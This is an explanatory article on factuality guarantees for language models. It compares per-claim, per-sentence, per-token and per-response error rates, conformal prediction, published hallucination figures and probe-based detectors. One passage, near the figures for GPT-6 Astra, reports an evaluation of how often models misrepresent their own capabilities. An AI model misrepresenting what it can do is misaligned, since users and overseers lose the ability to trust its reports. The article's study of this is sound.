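# Choosing the unit of output that a factuality guarantee should attach to

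## What is a factuality guarantee, and what can it cover?

A factuality guarantee is a statistical promise about how often a language model's text is true. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently whether or not they have the facts right, and researchers call the fluent falsehoods hallucinations. A guarantee limits how often hallucinations reach the reader, usually through a filter that withholds text that looks doubtful, though the model can still produce them. The provider chooses the limit in advance, say 10%, and a theorem ensures that the error rate stays below it on average, provided certain conditions hold.

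The ceiling means little until someone says what it is 10% of. A response consists of sentences, a sentence usually carries several claims, and the model writes all of it in tokens, the words and word fragments that it emits one at a time. Any of these can serve as the unit. Consider a short answer about a famous pilot:

> Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on 24 July 1898 in Atchison, Kansas. In 1932 she flew solo across the Atlantic.

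The text can be split into six claims: that Earhart was American, that she was an aviator, that she was born on 24 July, that she was born in 1898, that she was born in Atchison, Kansas, and that she flew solo across the Atlantic in 1932. Only the birth year is wrong; she was born in 1897. Five of the six claims are true, but only one of the two sentences is, because the wrong year makes the first one false. The response as a whole is also false. A provider that tolerates errors in 20% of units could therefore pass the text if the unit is the claim, but would have to fail it if the unit is the sentence or the whole response.

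Sentences like the first one about Earhart are common. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by the ChatGPT of the time mixed supported and unsupported information.

### Support by a reference

Under a factuality guarantee, a unit counts as factual when a stated reference supports it. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) define an output as correct if the reference entails it. Their reference can be as narrow as the Wikipedia pages on a topic or as broad as every fact that Google can reach. Min and colleagues likewise score claims against a source that the end user trusts, rather than a single global truth.

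This may look like philosophical caution. Earhart's birth year shows that it is a practical matter. Under Swopes (2017), in *Amelia Mary Earhart (24 July 1897– )*, an aviation-history page, a reader pointed out that the pilot's licence pictured there gives 1898. Swopes replied that sources list both years, that he had found no official birth document, and that a 1997 biography gives 1897. A photo caption in Blakemore (2025), in *Amelia Earhart's life is way more interesting than her mysterious death*, a National Geographic article, dates her 1898–1937. A checker armed with the biography rejects the example's birth year, while one whose web search turns up the caption accepts it, and then the whole response goes from false to true without a letter of it changing. (The Atlantic flight gives no such trouble. The FAA's *A Pilot of Many Firsts*, from the US aviation regulator, agrees on 1932.)

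References can also omit relevant facts, which happens more often than getting them wrong. Min and colleagues sampled 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported in biographies from PerplexityAI, a system with web search. In one case, Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. In seven, the annotators rejected the claim only after reading a whole page, often because an expected fact was missing.

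The choice of how to treat claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts can greatly change how many answers fail. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared two criteria on 900 answers to questions that came with short reference answers. Reference faithfulness fails an answer if any claim in it lacks support in the reference, while factual correctness fails it only if a claim contradicts the reference or asserts a specific untruth. The criteria therefore disagree about a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference. The researchers had seven language models grade the answers under instructions based on each criterion, and compared the grades with a human annotator's judgements of correctness. The annotator judged 147 answers from one small model, Mistral-7B, to be correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4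 flagged 144 of those under the faithfulness instruction and 40 under the correctness instruction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 and 24, so graders also interpret the same criterion differently. Neither criterion suits every task, and Valjakka and colleagues note that someone who asks for a summary of a document usually wants it to be faithful to the document.

Sources can also conflict. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would call that answer a hallucination, but a researcher in general question answering would not. Liu and colleagues conclude that every verdict requires a reference world and a rule for settling conflicts, and they allow three verdicts: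 true, false and unknown.

Benchmarks have to settle these matters by stipulation. *HALoGEN* (2025) fixes one source of truth for each task and acknowledges that a different source could give different verdicts. *HalluLens* (2025) defines hallucination as text inconsistent with the user's input or the training data, and factuality as agreement with established world knowledge, so a model that faithfully repeats outdated training data is unfactual but not hallucinating. When a checker uses live search, its verdicts also depend partly on luck. *HalluHard* (2026) points out that a widely used checker, which runs a series of web searches for each claim, can mark a true claim unsupported because the searches missed the right passage.

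What a factuality guarantee covers depends partly on how claims are labelled. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled theirs by hand with the help of Google, counting subjective statements as supported and unverifiable ones as unsupported. Another team could reverse those two decisions, use the same mathematics, and certify something different at the same 90% level.

### Measured rates, confidence scores and guarantees

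Once the reference is settled, a provider can offer readers different kinds of number. The simplest is a measured error rate. Human annotators working for Min and colleagues checked ChatGPT's biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia and found support for 58.3% of its claims, excluding prompts it declined to answer. That figure describes results on one test and changes nothing in the next biography. It also generalizes poorly, since ChatGPT's share of supported claims fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

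A scorer is a function that assigns a confidence score to each unit before anyone has checked it. It might give "Earhart was an aviator" 0.99 and the claim about her birth year 0.70. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that, for example, about 70% of claims scored 0.70 are true. Raw scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call a model's own probabilities a heuristic notion of uncertainty, which may be badly overfit to the training data. Even a calibrated score of 0.70 doesn't determine whether the reader should see the claim.

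*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) separates a claim's score from its verdict, which are easy to confuse because both are numbers. The score estimates how likely the claim is to be wrong, and the filter uses it to rank and drop claims. The verdict is the result of comparing the claim with the reference. Only the score is available when a user asks a new question.

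A guarantee links the score to the verdict. The provider collects past cases in which both are known and uses them to set a cut-off on the score. The provider can then state a probability that applies to the next, unchecked output.

### Split conformal prediction

Most factuality guarantees get that probability from split conformal prediction. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), Papadopoulos and colleagues first described the method in 2002, and a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues set out the wider framework. The method is easiest to understand through an example that doesn't involve language, such as a program that names the animal in a photograph. The program returns a set of names instead of one, with the promise that the set contains the right name.

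The procedure starts from a finished model and a calibration set, which is a collection of *n* fresh examples with known answers that the model never saw in training. It also needs a score function *s(x, y)*, which is large when answer *y* fits input *x* badly; one minus the model's probability for *y* will do. The provider computes the score of the correct answer for each calibration example and sorts the results from smallest to largest. Then comes the choice of a tolerated error rate α and the reading-off of a single number, the quantile q̂, which is the score at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ in the sorted list (the brackets mean rounding up). For a new input, the program returns every answer whose score is no larger than q̂:

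$$C(X_{n+1}) = \{\,y : s(X_{n+1}, y) \le \hat{q}\,\}, \qquad P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and α is 0.1, so the quantile is the 90th smallest score. If nothing distinguishes the new example from the old ones, its unknown score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is essentially the whole proof, and it assumes nothing about the model. It works for any number *n* of calibration examples, but α must be at least 1/(n+1) for the cut-off to be one of their scores.

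The condition that nothing distinguishes the new example from the calibration examples is called exchangeability. Formally, a sequence is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source have this property, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeability fails if a provider calibrates on questions about celebrities and then opens the service to questions about drug doses. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that their guarantee may be lost if the inputs change drastically.

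Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the coverage guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, because the method then returns large, arbitrary sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a classifier can always meet the guarantee by returning every possible label. A system that produces text can always meet it by returning an empty answer, which contains no false claim. The guarantee is therefore easy to meet, and whether the output is worth reading depends on the quality of the scorer.

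The other large qualification is that the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all questions but not necessarily for any particular question or topic. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups making up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that is always right for the first group and always wrong for the second has 90% coverage. Because ChatGPT's accuracy fell steeply with obscurity, a realistic worry for biographies is that the errors could be concentrated among the people whose details are hardest for a reader to check. No method can guarantee the target rate for every individual input without further assumptions.

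The average also covers all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, although a provider normally draws one set and keeps it. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that the actual coverage will typically lie between 88% and 92%. Annotating 1,000 long responses by hand is expensive. Mohri and Hashimoto annotated 50 for each dataset, repeatedly split them in half for calibration and testing, and found that the share of fully correct outputs had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits. Part of that spread must come from the small test halves, but 25 calibration examples are still too few for a provider to treat the promised percentage as accurate to the nearest point.

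### Scored, removed, promised about

The animal classifier scores labels, leaves out labels and tries to capture a label. With text, the unit that the scorer rates, the unit that the filter deletes and the unit that the guarantee's probability refers to can differ. Papers tend to call a method "claim-level" because it scores and deletes claims, but a user who wants to know what to rely on needs to know which unit the probability refers to.

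The best-known method, by Mohri and Hashimoto, scores and filters individual claims, but its guarantee applies to the whole response. A model splits the answer into claims, and the filter removes those with low scores. With probability at least 1−α, all the remaining claims are supported by the reference. Suppose the only unsupported claim in an answer about Earhart is her birth year. If the filter deletes the year, the answer passes. If it deletes her birthplace and keeps the year, the answer fails, just as it would have without filtering. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which deals with systems that answer from retrieved documents, also filters claims but guarantees the whole response. At its targets of 90% and 95%, a response fails if even one of the retained claims is unsupported.

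*IntroConformal* (2026) also scores and removes individual claims, in its case from the output of models that describe images, with the image as the reference. But it bounds the expected share of unsupported claims among those that remain, counting that share as zero if no claims remain. If the bound were 20% and every answer had one false claim in six, like the unedited Earhart text, the average share would be about 17%. The system would meet this guarantee even though every response would contain a falsehood and so count as a failure under Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee.

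A guarantee can apply to a set of whole answers rather than to individual claims. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), the model writes several candidate answers to one question, a verifier scores each as a whole, and the system keeps those that score well enough. The guarantee is that the returned set contains at least one correct answer. A set with two versions of the Earhart text, one giving 1897 and the other 1898, meets this guarantee, but the reader still has to work out which year is right.

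## How does an error rate per claim relate to one per response?

A provider that knows only that 2% of its model's claims are false can't tell how many of the model's responses contain a false claim, because that also depends on how many claims each response makes and whether the false ones tend to occur together.

Suppose that every response makes *n* claims and that each claim is false with probability *p*. Whatever the pattern of errors, the chance of at least one false claim lies between two limits:

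$$p \;\le\; P(\text{at least one false claim}) \;\le\; np .$$

The chance that a response contains at least one false claim is as low as *p* when errors are fully clustered, so that the claims in a response are either all false or all true. It reaches *np* (or 100%, if *np* is larger) when errors are spread as thinly as possible across responses. If errors are independent, all *n* claims are true with probability (1−*p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false claim is 1−(1−*p*)ⁿ.

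If a response has 25 claims and the error rate per claim is 2%, the chance that it contains at least one false claim is 2% under full clustering, about 40% under independence and 50% at the upper limit. The average response contains half a false claim in all three cases, but the average flawed response contains 25 under full clustering, about 1.3 under independence and one at the upper limit. In general, the share of flawed responses equals the average number of false claims per response divided by the average number per flawed response. This holds whether or not errors are independent, so it is useful for reading published figures.

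Now suppose the provider wants 90% of its 25-claim responses to be free of errors. If errors are independent, *p* can be at most about 0.42%. A provider that doesn't know how errors cluster can divide the tolerated 10% by 25 and aim for 0.4%, or one false claim in 250, which is only slightly stricter. Only strong clustering would allow a much higher rate, up to 10% if the claims in each response were either all true or all false.

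Real errors cluster to some extent. A model that gives Amelia Earhart's birth year as 1898 instead of 1897 will probably also give her age when she flew the Atlantic as 33 instead of 34. The error rate per response also depends on length. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, about 10% of five-claim responses contain a falsehood, compared with 87% of 100-claim responses.

### The preface paradox

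David Makinson described a similar situation in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). An author has checked and believes every statement in her book, but she writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is true, the preface is wrong.

The paradox relies on the principle that someone who believes several things should also believe that they are all true. But a reader can be 98% confident in each of 25 independent claims and only 60% confident that all of them are true. Some philosophers abandon the principle, while others keep it and conclude that a high probability isn't enough for belief. Either way, 98% accuracy per claim supports relying on any one claim, but gives much weaker support to a conclusion that needs all 25.

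### Family-wise error and false discovery

Statisticians who run many tests at once have two standard targets that correspond to these error rates. A geneticist who tests 10,000 genes for a link to a disease will probably get some false positives. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family of tests. The false discovery rate, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995, is the expected share of positives that are false.

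For text, the family is the response and a positive is a claim that the reader gets to see. If a response shows *R* claims, of which *V* are false, the two targets are

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The maximum in the second formula sets the share to zero when a response shows no claims. Because *V*/*R* is zero for a clean response and at most one for a flawed response, the false discovery rate cannot exceed the family-wise rate. A provider that keeps the family-wise rate below 10% therefore keeps the false discovery rate below 10% too. The reverse doesn't hold, since one false claim in every response, as in the Earhart text, puts the family-wise rate at 100%.

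Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee limits the family-wise error rate, which here is the chance that a response contains at least one false claim. Methods that control the share of false claims limit something closer to the false discovery rate. The Bonferroni correction is a standard way to control family-wise error. For a response with 25 claims and a 10% limit, it allows each claim an error rate of 10%/25 = 0.4%, and the limit holds even if errors in different claims are correlated.

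Mathematically, the family could be a whole session instead of a single response. If someone asks ten questions in a session and each answer has a 90% chance of being free of errors, the chance that all ten are free of errors is about 35%, assuming errors in different answers are independent.

### Pooling claims or averaging over responses

A provider can calculate a claim-level error rate in two ways. It can pool the claims from all responses and divide the number of false ones by the total, or it can work out the share of false claims in each response and average the shares. If one response has one false claim out of two and another has one out of 48, the pooled rate is 4% and the average over responses is 26%. The response-level error rate is 100%, because both responses contain a false claim.

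Pooling the claims from all responses and computing one error rate gives long responses more weight than averaging the error rates of individual responses. The pooled rate is the probability that a claim drawn at random from everything the service writes is false, whereas the average is that probability for a claim drawn at random from the answer to a random question. The false discovery rate is an average over responses, and so is the score that Min and colleagues use in *FActScore*.

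When responses differ in length, the lower limit from the start of the section applies to the average but not to the pooled rate. If nine responses each make one true claim and a tenth response makes eleven false ones, the pooled error rate is 55%, although only 10% of the responses contain an error.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the safety report for an August 2026 update to two ChatGPT models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, gives both rates. It reports the percentage of claims, pooled across responses, that contain a factual error, and the percentage of responses with at least one. A language model with web access grades the responses. The prompts come from three deliberately difficult sets: conversations heavy in facts, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions, so the rates don't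 describe everyday use. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model, Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower on all three sets. Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the others.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), uses the response as its unit. It reports that responses to financial, medical and legal prompts with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna.

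According to the same announcement, Sol's answers should be more focused. This could explain some of the improvement, since a shorter answer has fewer chances to go wrong. On HealthBench, a test made up of health conversations, Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, 21% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If the number of claims also fell by 21%, the error rate per claim stayed the same, and errors were independent, then at most 21% fewer responses would contain an error. The 68% drop was measured on different prompts, but brevity probably accounts for only a small part of it.

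For its next flagship, OpenAI reported hallucinations per response rather than per claim. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users had flagged, and gives the share of responses with any error and whether the new model repeats the error the user complained about. OpenAI says Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A different "hallucination rate" for Astra received more attention. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the figure on the launch page went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Two Stanford researchers told her that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. The figure probably measures how often Astra misrepresents its own capabilities, rather than how often its factual claims are wrong. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an evaluation in which Astra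 was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, and the two models' scores of 4.2% and 12.2% fit that ratio.

Anthropic uses another unit, the answer to a question, when it tests its Claude Mythos 5.1 model on factual questions without access to sources. It sorts the results into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions.

The clearest pair of absolute figures is older and comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports on prompts representative of real ChatGPT use, with web browsing switched on. The *System Card* also gives the number of correct claims per response, from which we can calculate the total number of claims. The fourth column of the table shows how many responses would contain an error of any size if errors were independent and every response had the average length.

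| Model | False claims | Claims per response (derived) | Responses with any error, if independent | Responses with a major error (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

gpt-5-thinking has almost the same error rate per claim as per response, but the claim rate includes minor errors, while the response rate counts only responses with a major error. The average response from gpt-5-thinking contains about 0.34 false claims. If all of them were in the 4.8% of responses with a major error, those responses would average seven false claims each, in a test where the average response made only seven or eight claims. It is much more likely that many other responses had only minor errors. The share of responses with any error could be as high as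 34%, so a reader who took 4.8% for that share could be badly misled.

Counting only major errors also affects the comparison between models. gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer false claims than o3 and had 78% fewer responses with a major error. If errors were independent across claims, the share of responses with any error would fall from 70% to 29%, a drop of 58%. A natural explanation for the larger measured drop is that major errors declined faster than minor ones, though a change in how errors cluster within responses could also contribute.

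The grader also adds uncertainty. When people independently assessed claims that it had extracted, they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, a grader's false alarms accumulate over a response just as a model's errors do. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of true claims, independently of one another, it would raise a low claim-level error rate by about one percentage point, but would fail 22% of 25-claim responses that contained no errors.

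No fixed factor converts one rate into the other. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, a later OpenAI test put the same GPT-5 model at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses with a major error. The claim rate is a quarter of that in the first test, but the response rate is higher. Elite Content Marketer, a marketing site, gives 3.1% of claims and 10.9% of responses for GPT-5.2 without browsing. The response rate is about the same as the claim rate in the first test, nearly seven times as high in the second and three and a half times as high in the third. The last two pairs of figures are second-hand, but differences in answer length and in the clustering and severity of errors could easily produce such a range.

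### Why GPT-5.4 improved more on claims than on responses

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it said that on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The announcement gives these relative changes without the underlying rates, so the difference between them could have several explanations.

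One possible explanation is that most responses to such prompts contained errors to begin with. With 25 independent claims per response, lowering the claim error rate from 6% to 4% removes a third of the false claims, but the share of flawed responses only falls from 79% to 64%, a relative drop of 19%. That is very close to what OpenAI reported. If the claim error rate instead fell from 0.6% to 0.4%, the share of flawed responses would drop by 32%. Prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them are likely to have high error rates, as OpenAI says of the similar set it used for Astra.

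The new model may also have improved most on the worst answers. An answer that goes from three false claims to one still counts as flawed. If answer length stayed the same, the reported figures imply that the average number of false claims per flawed response fell by about 18%. High starting rates and uneven improvement would each lower that average.

Longer answers could also produce the gap. If errors were rare, 22% more claims per response would turn a 33% improvement per claim into an 18% improvement per response. But the evidence on length conflicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports average HealthBench answers of 3,311 characters for GPT-5.4 and 2,676 for GPT-5.2, so the newer model's answers were 24% longer. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave 2,275 and 2,645 characters on the same test, so the newer model's answers were 14% shorter.

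## What can be guaranteed about tokens and sentences?

Tokens and sentences have a practical advantage over claims because a simple program can find where they begin and end. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens by a fixed procedure, and a standard tool such as spaCy marks the sentence boundaries. Extracting claims requires a language model to rewrite the text as short statements, and a different model might write a different list. A guarantee about tokens or sentences avoids that disagreement. However, the existing guarantees for tokens concern which word is likely to come next, so a reader can learn almost nothing from them about whether the text is true.

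### Conformal nucleus sampling

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and drawing one. Drawing from the whole vocabulary sometimes produces gibberish, so many systems exclude the least likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-*p* sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than *p*, often 0.9.

Suppose a model has written "Amelia Earhart was born in" and assigns a probability of 50% to "1898", 30% to "1897", 12% to "Atchison", 5% to "Kansas" and 3% to everything else. (Real tokenizers may split a year in two, but that doesn't affect the example.) With *p* at 0.9, the set consists of "1898", "1897" and "Atchison", whose probabilities add up to 92%.

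The 0.9 sounds like a promise that the set contains the right word nine times in ten. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, checked whether it does, and used split conformal prediction to correct it. Their score for a calibration example is the total probability of the true next word and of every word at least as likely:

$$s_t = \sum_{i \,:\, p_t(i)\, \ge\, p_t(y_t)} p_t(i).$$

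The score is 0.80 if the text in the example continues with "1897" and 0.92 if it continues with "Atchison". The quantile of these scores replaces *p*. Under exchangeability, the usual coverage guarantee then holds for the next word, and the coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(*n*+1).

Ravfogel and colleagues ran OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and collected about 246,000 next-word distributions. The models were overconfident at every target level, so *p* had to be set higher than the intended coverage. Larger models were slightly worse. The overconfidence was greatest where the probabilities were most concentrated, particularly when the true next word was a function word such as "the" or "of". They therefore set a separate threshold for each of ten levels of entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The correction hardly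 changed the generated text's quality on two automatic measures.

The theorem assumes that examples are exchangeable, but the words of a text are not. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a result for sequences in which distant words are nearly independent, but it lowers the guaranteed coverage by an amount that is hard to know or bound. They also repeated the calibration with only one word from each sentence, which comes close to satisfying the assumption, and got similar thresholds.

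Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, took up the problem directly. Before each new token, their method looks up the 100 calibration contexts that are most similar to the current one, judging by the model's internal activations. It weights their scores by closeness and computes a fresh threshold. The guarantee becomes

$$P(Y \in C) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_{k} \tilde{w}_k\,\varepsilon_k ,$$

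where *w̃ₖ* is the normalized weight of neighbour *k* and *εₖ* measures how much its distribution differs from that of the current context. Nobody knows the *εₖ*, so the formula doesn't give a provider a number to publish. The weights also depend on the data, which departs from the assumptions of the original proof.

Measured coverage was still fairly close to the 90% target. It was 83–84% for a small model translating German into English, 89% for a larger one, and 94% for a small OPT model on web text. The OPT model's sets contained 17% of the vocabulary on average, or roughly 8,500 tokens. Conformal nucleus sampling covered 99% on the same text, but its sets averaged 90% of the vocabulary.

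### Why a covered token doesn't make a true statement

Even if the token guarantee held exactly at α = 0.1, it would give no assurance that the stated birth year for Earhart is correct, for several reasons.

The "correct" token is whichever one came next in a reference text. If that text contains "born in Atchison" and the model generates "born in Kansas", the token "Kansas" counts as incorrect although both statements are true. If the reference text contains an error, the erroneous token counts as correct.

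Even when the reference is right, the guarantee is only that the set contains the correct token, and the model then draws from the set at random. In the example above, the set contains "1897", so it counts as a success. But the model will write "1898" in 54% of cases, because that token has 50 of the set's 92 percentage points. Making the guarantee stricter by raising the coverage from 90% to 99% enlarges the set and lets in more wrong answers, whereas making a filter on claims stricter removes text.

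The coverage is also an average over all tokens, most of which carry no factual risk. The two-sentence text about Earhart has 22 words. A method could leave the correct birth year and birthplace out of its sets every time, cover the other 20 words, and still exceed 90% coverage.

Finally, the calibration assumes that everything written so far is the reference text. Ulmer and colleagues could measure coverage only by feeding the reference words into the model one by one and checking each time whether the prediction set contained the next one. When a model writes freely, there is no reference continuation to cover. Once it has written "1898", the most suitable next tokens may fit the wrong year. Ulmer and colleagues warn that a conformal guarantee could create "a false sense of security".

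Some methods instead build sets of whole sequences using beam search, which extends several promising partial texts in parallel. *CoVeR* (2025) points out that their performance depends heavily on the quality of the search. A sequence-level set addresses the accumulation of misses from one token to the next, but it still guarantees only that a reference text is somewhere among the candidates.

### Token uncertainty as evidence about claims

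Token probabilities are more useful as evidence about larger units. If a model splits its probability for a birth year between 1897 and 1898, the claim about that year deserves suspicion. But probabilities also spread out for harmless reasons.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. A model may be uncertain about what to mention next (a birth date or a birthplace), about wording ("aviator" or "pilot"), or about the fact itself. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error, so their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is designed to remove the other two kinds.

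For each word, the method takes the ten most likely alternatives and puts each in the word's place. A small language-inference model, trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, compares the results with the original. Alternatives that preserve the meaning count in the word's favour, those that contradict it count against, and unrelated ones drop out:

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning})+P(\text{contradiction})}, \qquad \text{uncertainty of a claim}=1-\prod_{j}\mathrm{CCP}(x_j).$$

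Suppose the model gives "aviator" 50%, "pilot" 30% and an unrelated continuation 20%. If "pilot" counts as meaning the same as "aviator", the CCP is 80/80, or 1. For the birth year, suppose the model gives "1898" 50%, "1897" 30% and an unrelated continuation 20%. The CCP is then 50/80, or 0.63. The raw probability is 50% in both cases, but only the year looks doubtful under CCP.

Researchers mostly compare such scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen false unit is scored as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On English biographies from four models, CCP had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for raw probability. When people checked 100 claims from one of the models, CCP reached 0.78 and the automatic FActScore checker, which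 consults Wikipedia, reached 0.72. This sample is too small to establish that CCP is better, but CCP was at least competitive with FActScore while using a signal from inside the model instead of looking facts up.

This approach gives up the mechanical boundaries. Fadeeva and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract the claims and then matched their words back to the original tokens. The matching failed for about 5% of one model's claims. CCP also can't detect an error that the model makes with confidence. If the training data consistently gave 1898, the model would concentrate probability on the wrong year and the claim would look safe.

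*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor, replaces the language-inference model with counts of which tokens appear next to each other on Wikipedia. Tokens with the same neighbours, such as "699" and "499" in prices, can usually stand in for each other, so the method treats them as contradictory. Tokens with different neighbours, such as "an" and "the", count as compatible. A claim scores as uncertain when its probability is spread over contradictory tokens.

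In tests on 16 models and four languages, the new method added 5.6% to generation time without a graphics processor, while versions of CCP with comparable accuracy added 46% even with one. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured 3–8% for CCP in their own setup. CCP remained slightly better overall. But among the claims each method rated most suspicious, up to the point where it had caught 20% of the false ones, average precision was 78% for the new method and 69% for CCP. So even in the range where the new method works best, roughly one flag in five was a false alarm, and the method missed at least four false claims in five.

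### Probes for invented entities

Claim scores also cause a delay in live use, because a system can't extract a claim until the sentence is complete. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this delay by looking for invented entities, such as names, dates, places and citations. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, so a detector can flag it as the model writes it.

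Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For each token *i*, it computes

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i + b),$$

where **h***ᵢ* is the activation vector at a late layer, **w** and *b* are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To get training labels, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each entity in thousands of long answers. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error often sits in one place. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the final "02" may be wrong.

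On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trained small additions to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. It reached 0.71 and takes far more compute. Probes trained on one model's answers also worked on other models' answers.

These figures are limited by the accuracy of the labels. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It also counted an entity as invented if the search found too little information. A probe for entities could also easily miss a false statement that contains no invented name or date, such as the claim that Earhart gave up flying when she married.

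Several later detectors pursue the same idea. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) combines several signals and notes that probes that locate each wrong token score lower than probes that judge a whole response. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates its detector by the overlap between the tokens it flags and those that annotators marked as wrong. An error rate based on such annotations depends on how much text annotators mark for each error. For the same mistake in "24 July 1898", they could mark the whole date, the year or its last two digits, and each choice would give a different share of false tokens.

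*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) uses probes to correct text as well as flag it. One probe finds entities in the output of Google's Gemma 3 12B, and another estimates whether each is false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged entity. Other probes grade its attempts, and the grades are the reward in training. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Corrections to the flagged entities themselves accounted for only 13 percentage points of that, and 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing the answer, which made the text that followed more accurate. A filter applied to the finished answer can't provide that benefit.

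None of these systems guarantees an error rate, though a provider could add a guarantee to a probe by calibrating the cut-off so that the probe has at least a 90% chance of flagging a false entity. The guarantee would cover only entities that the labelling procedure marks as false.

### The same answers graded by claim and by sentence

A sentence, unlike a token, can be true or false. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough comparison of sentences with claims. Five models answered 500 requests for biographies and 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. spaCy split the answers into sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash split them into claims, then graded every sentence and claim against the relevant Wikipedia article.

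The researchers also sampled ten more answers to each question. The detection methods are based on the idea that a model will repeat what it has learned well and vary what it makes up. The simplest uses a language-inference model to estimate how strongly each of the ten answers supports a unit, and averages the results. Others match each sentence with the most similar one in every new answer, or build a network of claims and answers and look for claims with many connections. Question-based methods turn a unit into a question, ask the model that question several times and check whether the answers agree.

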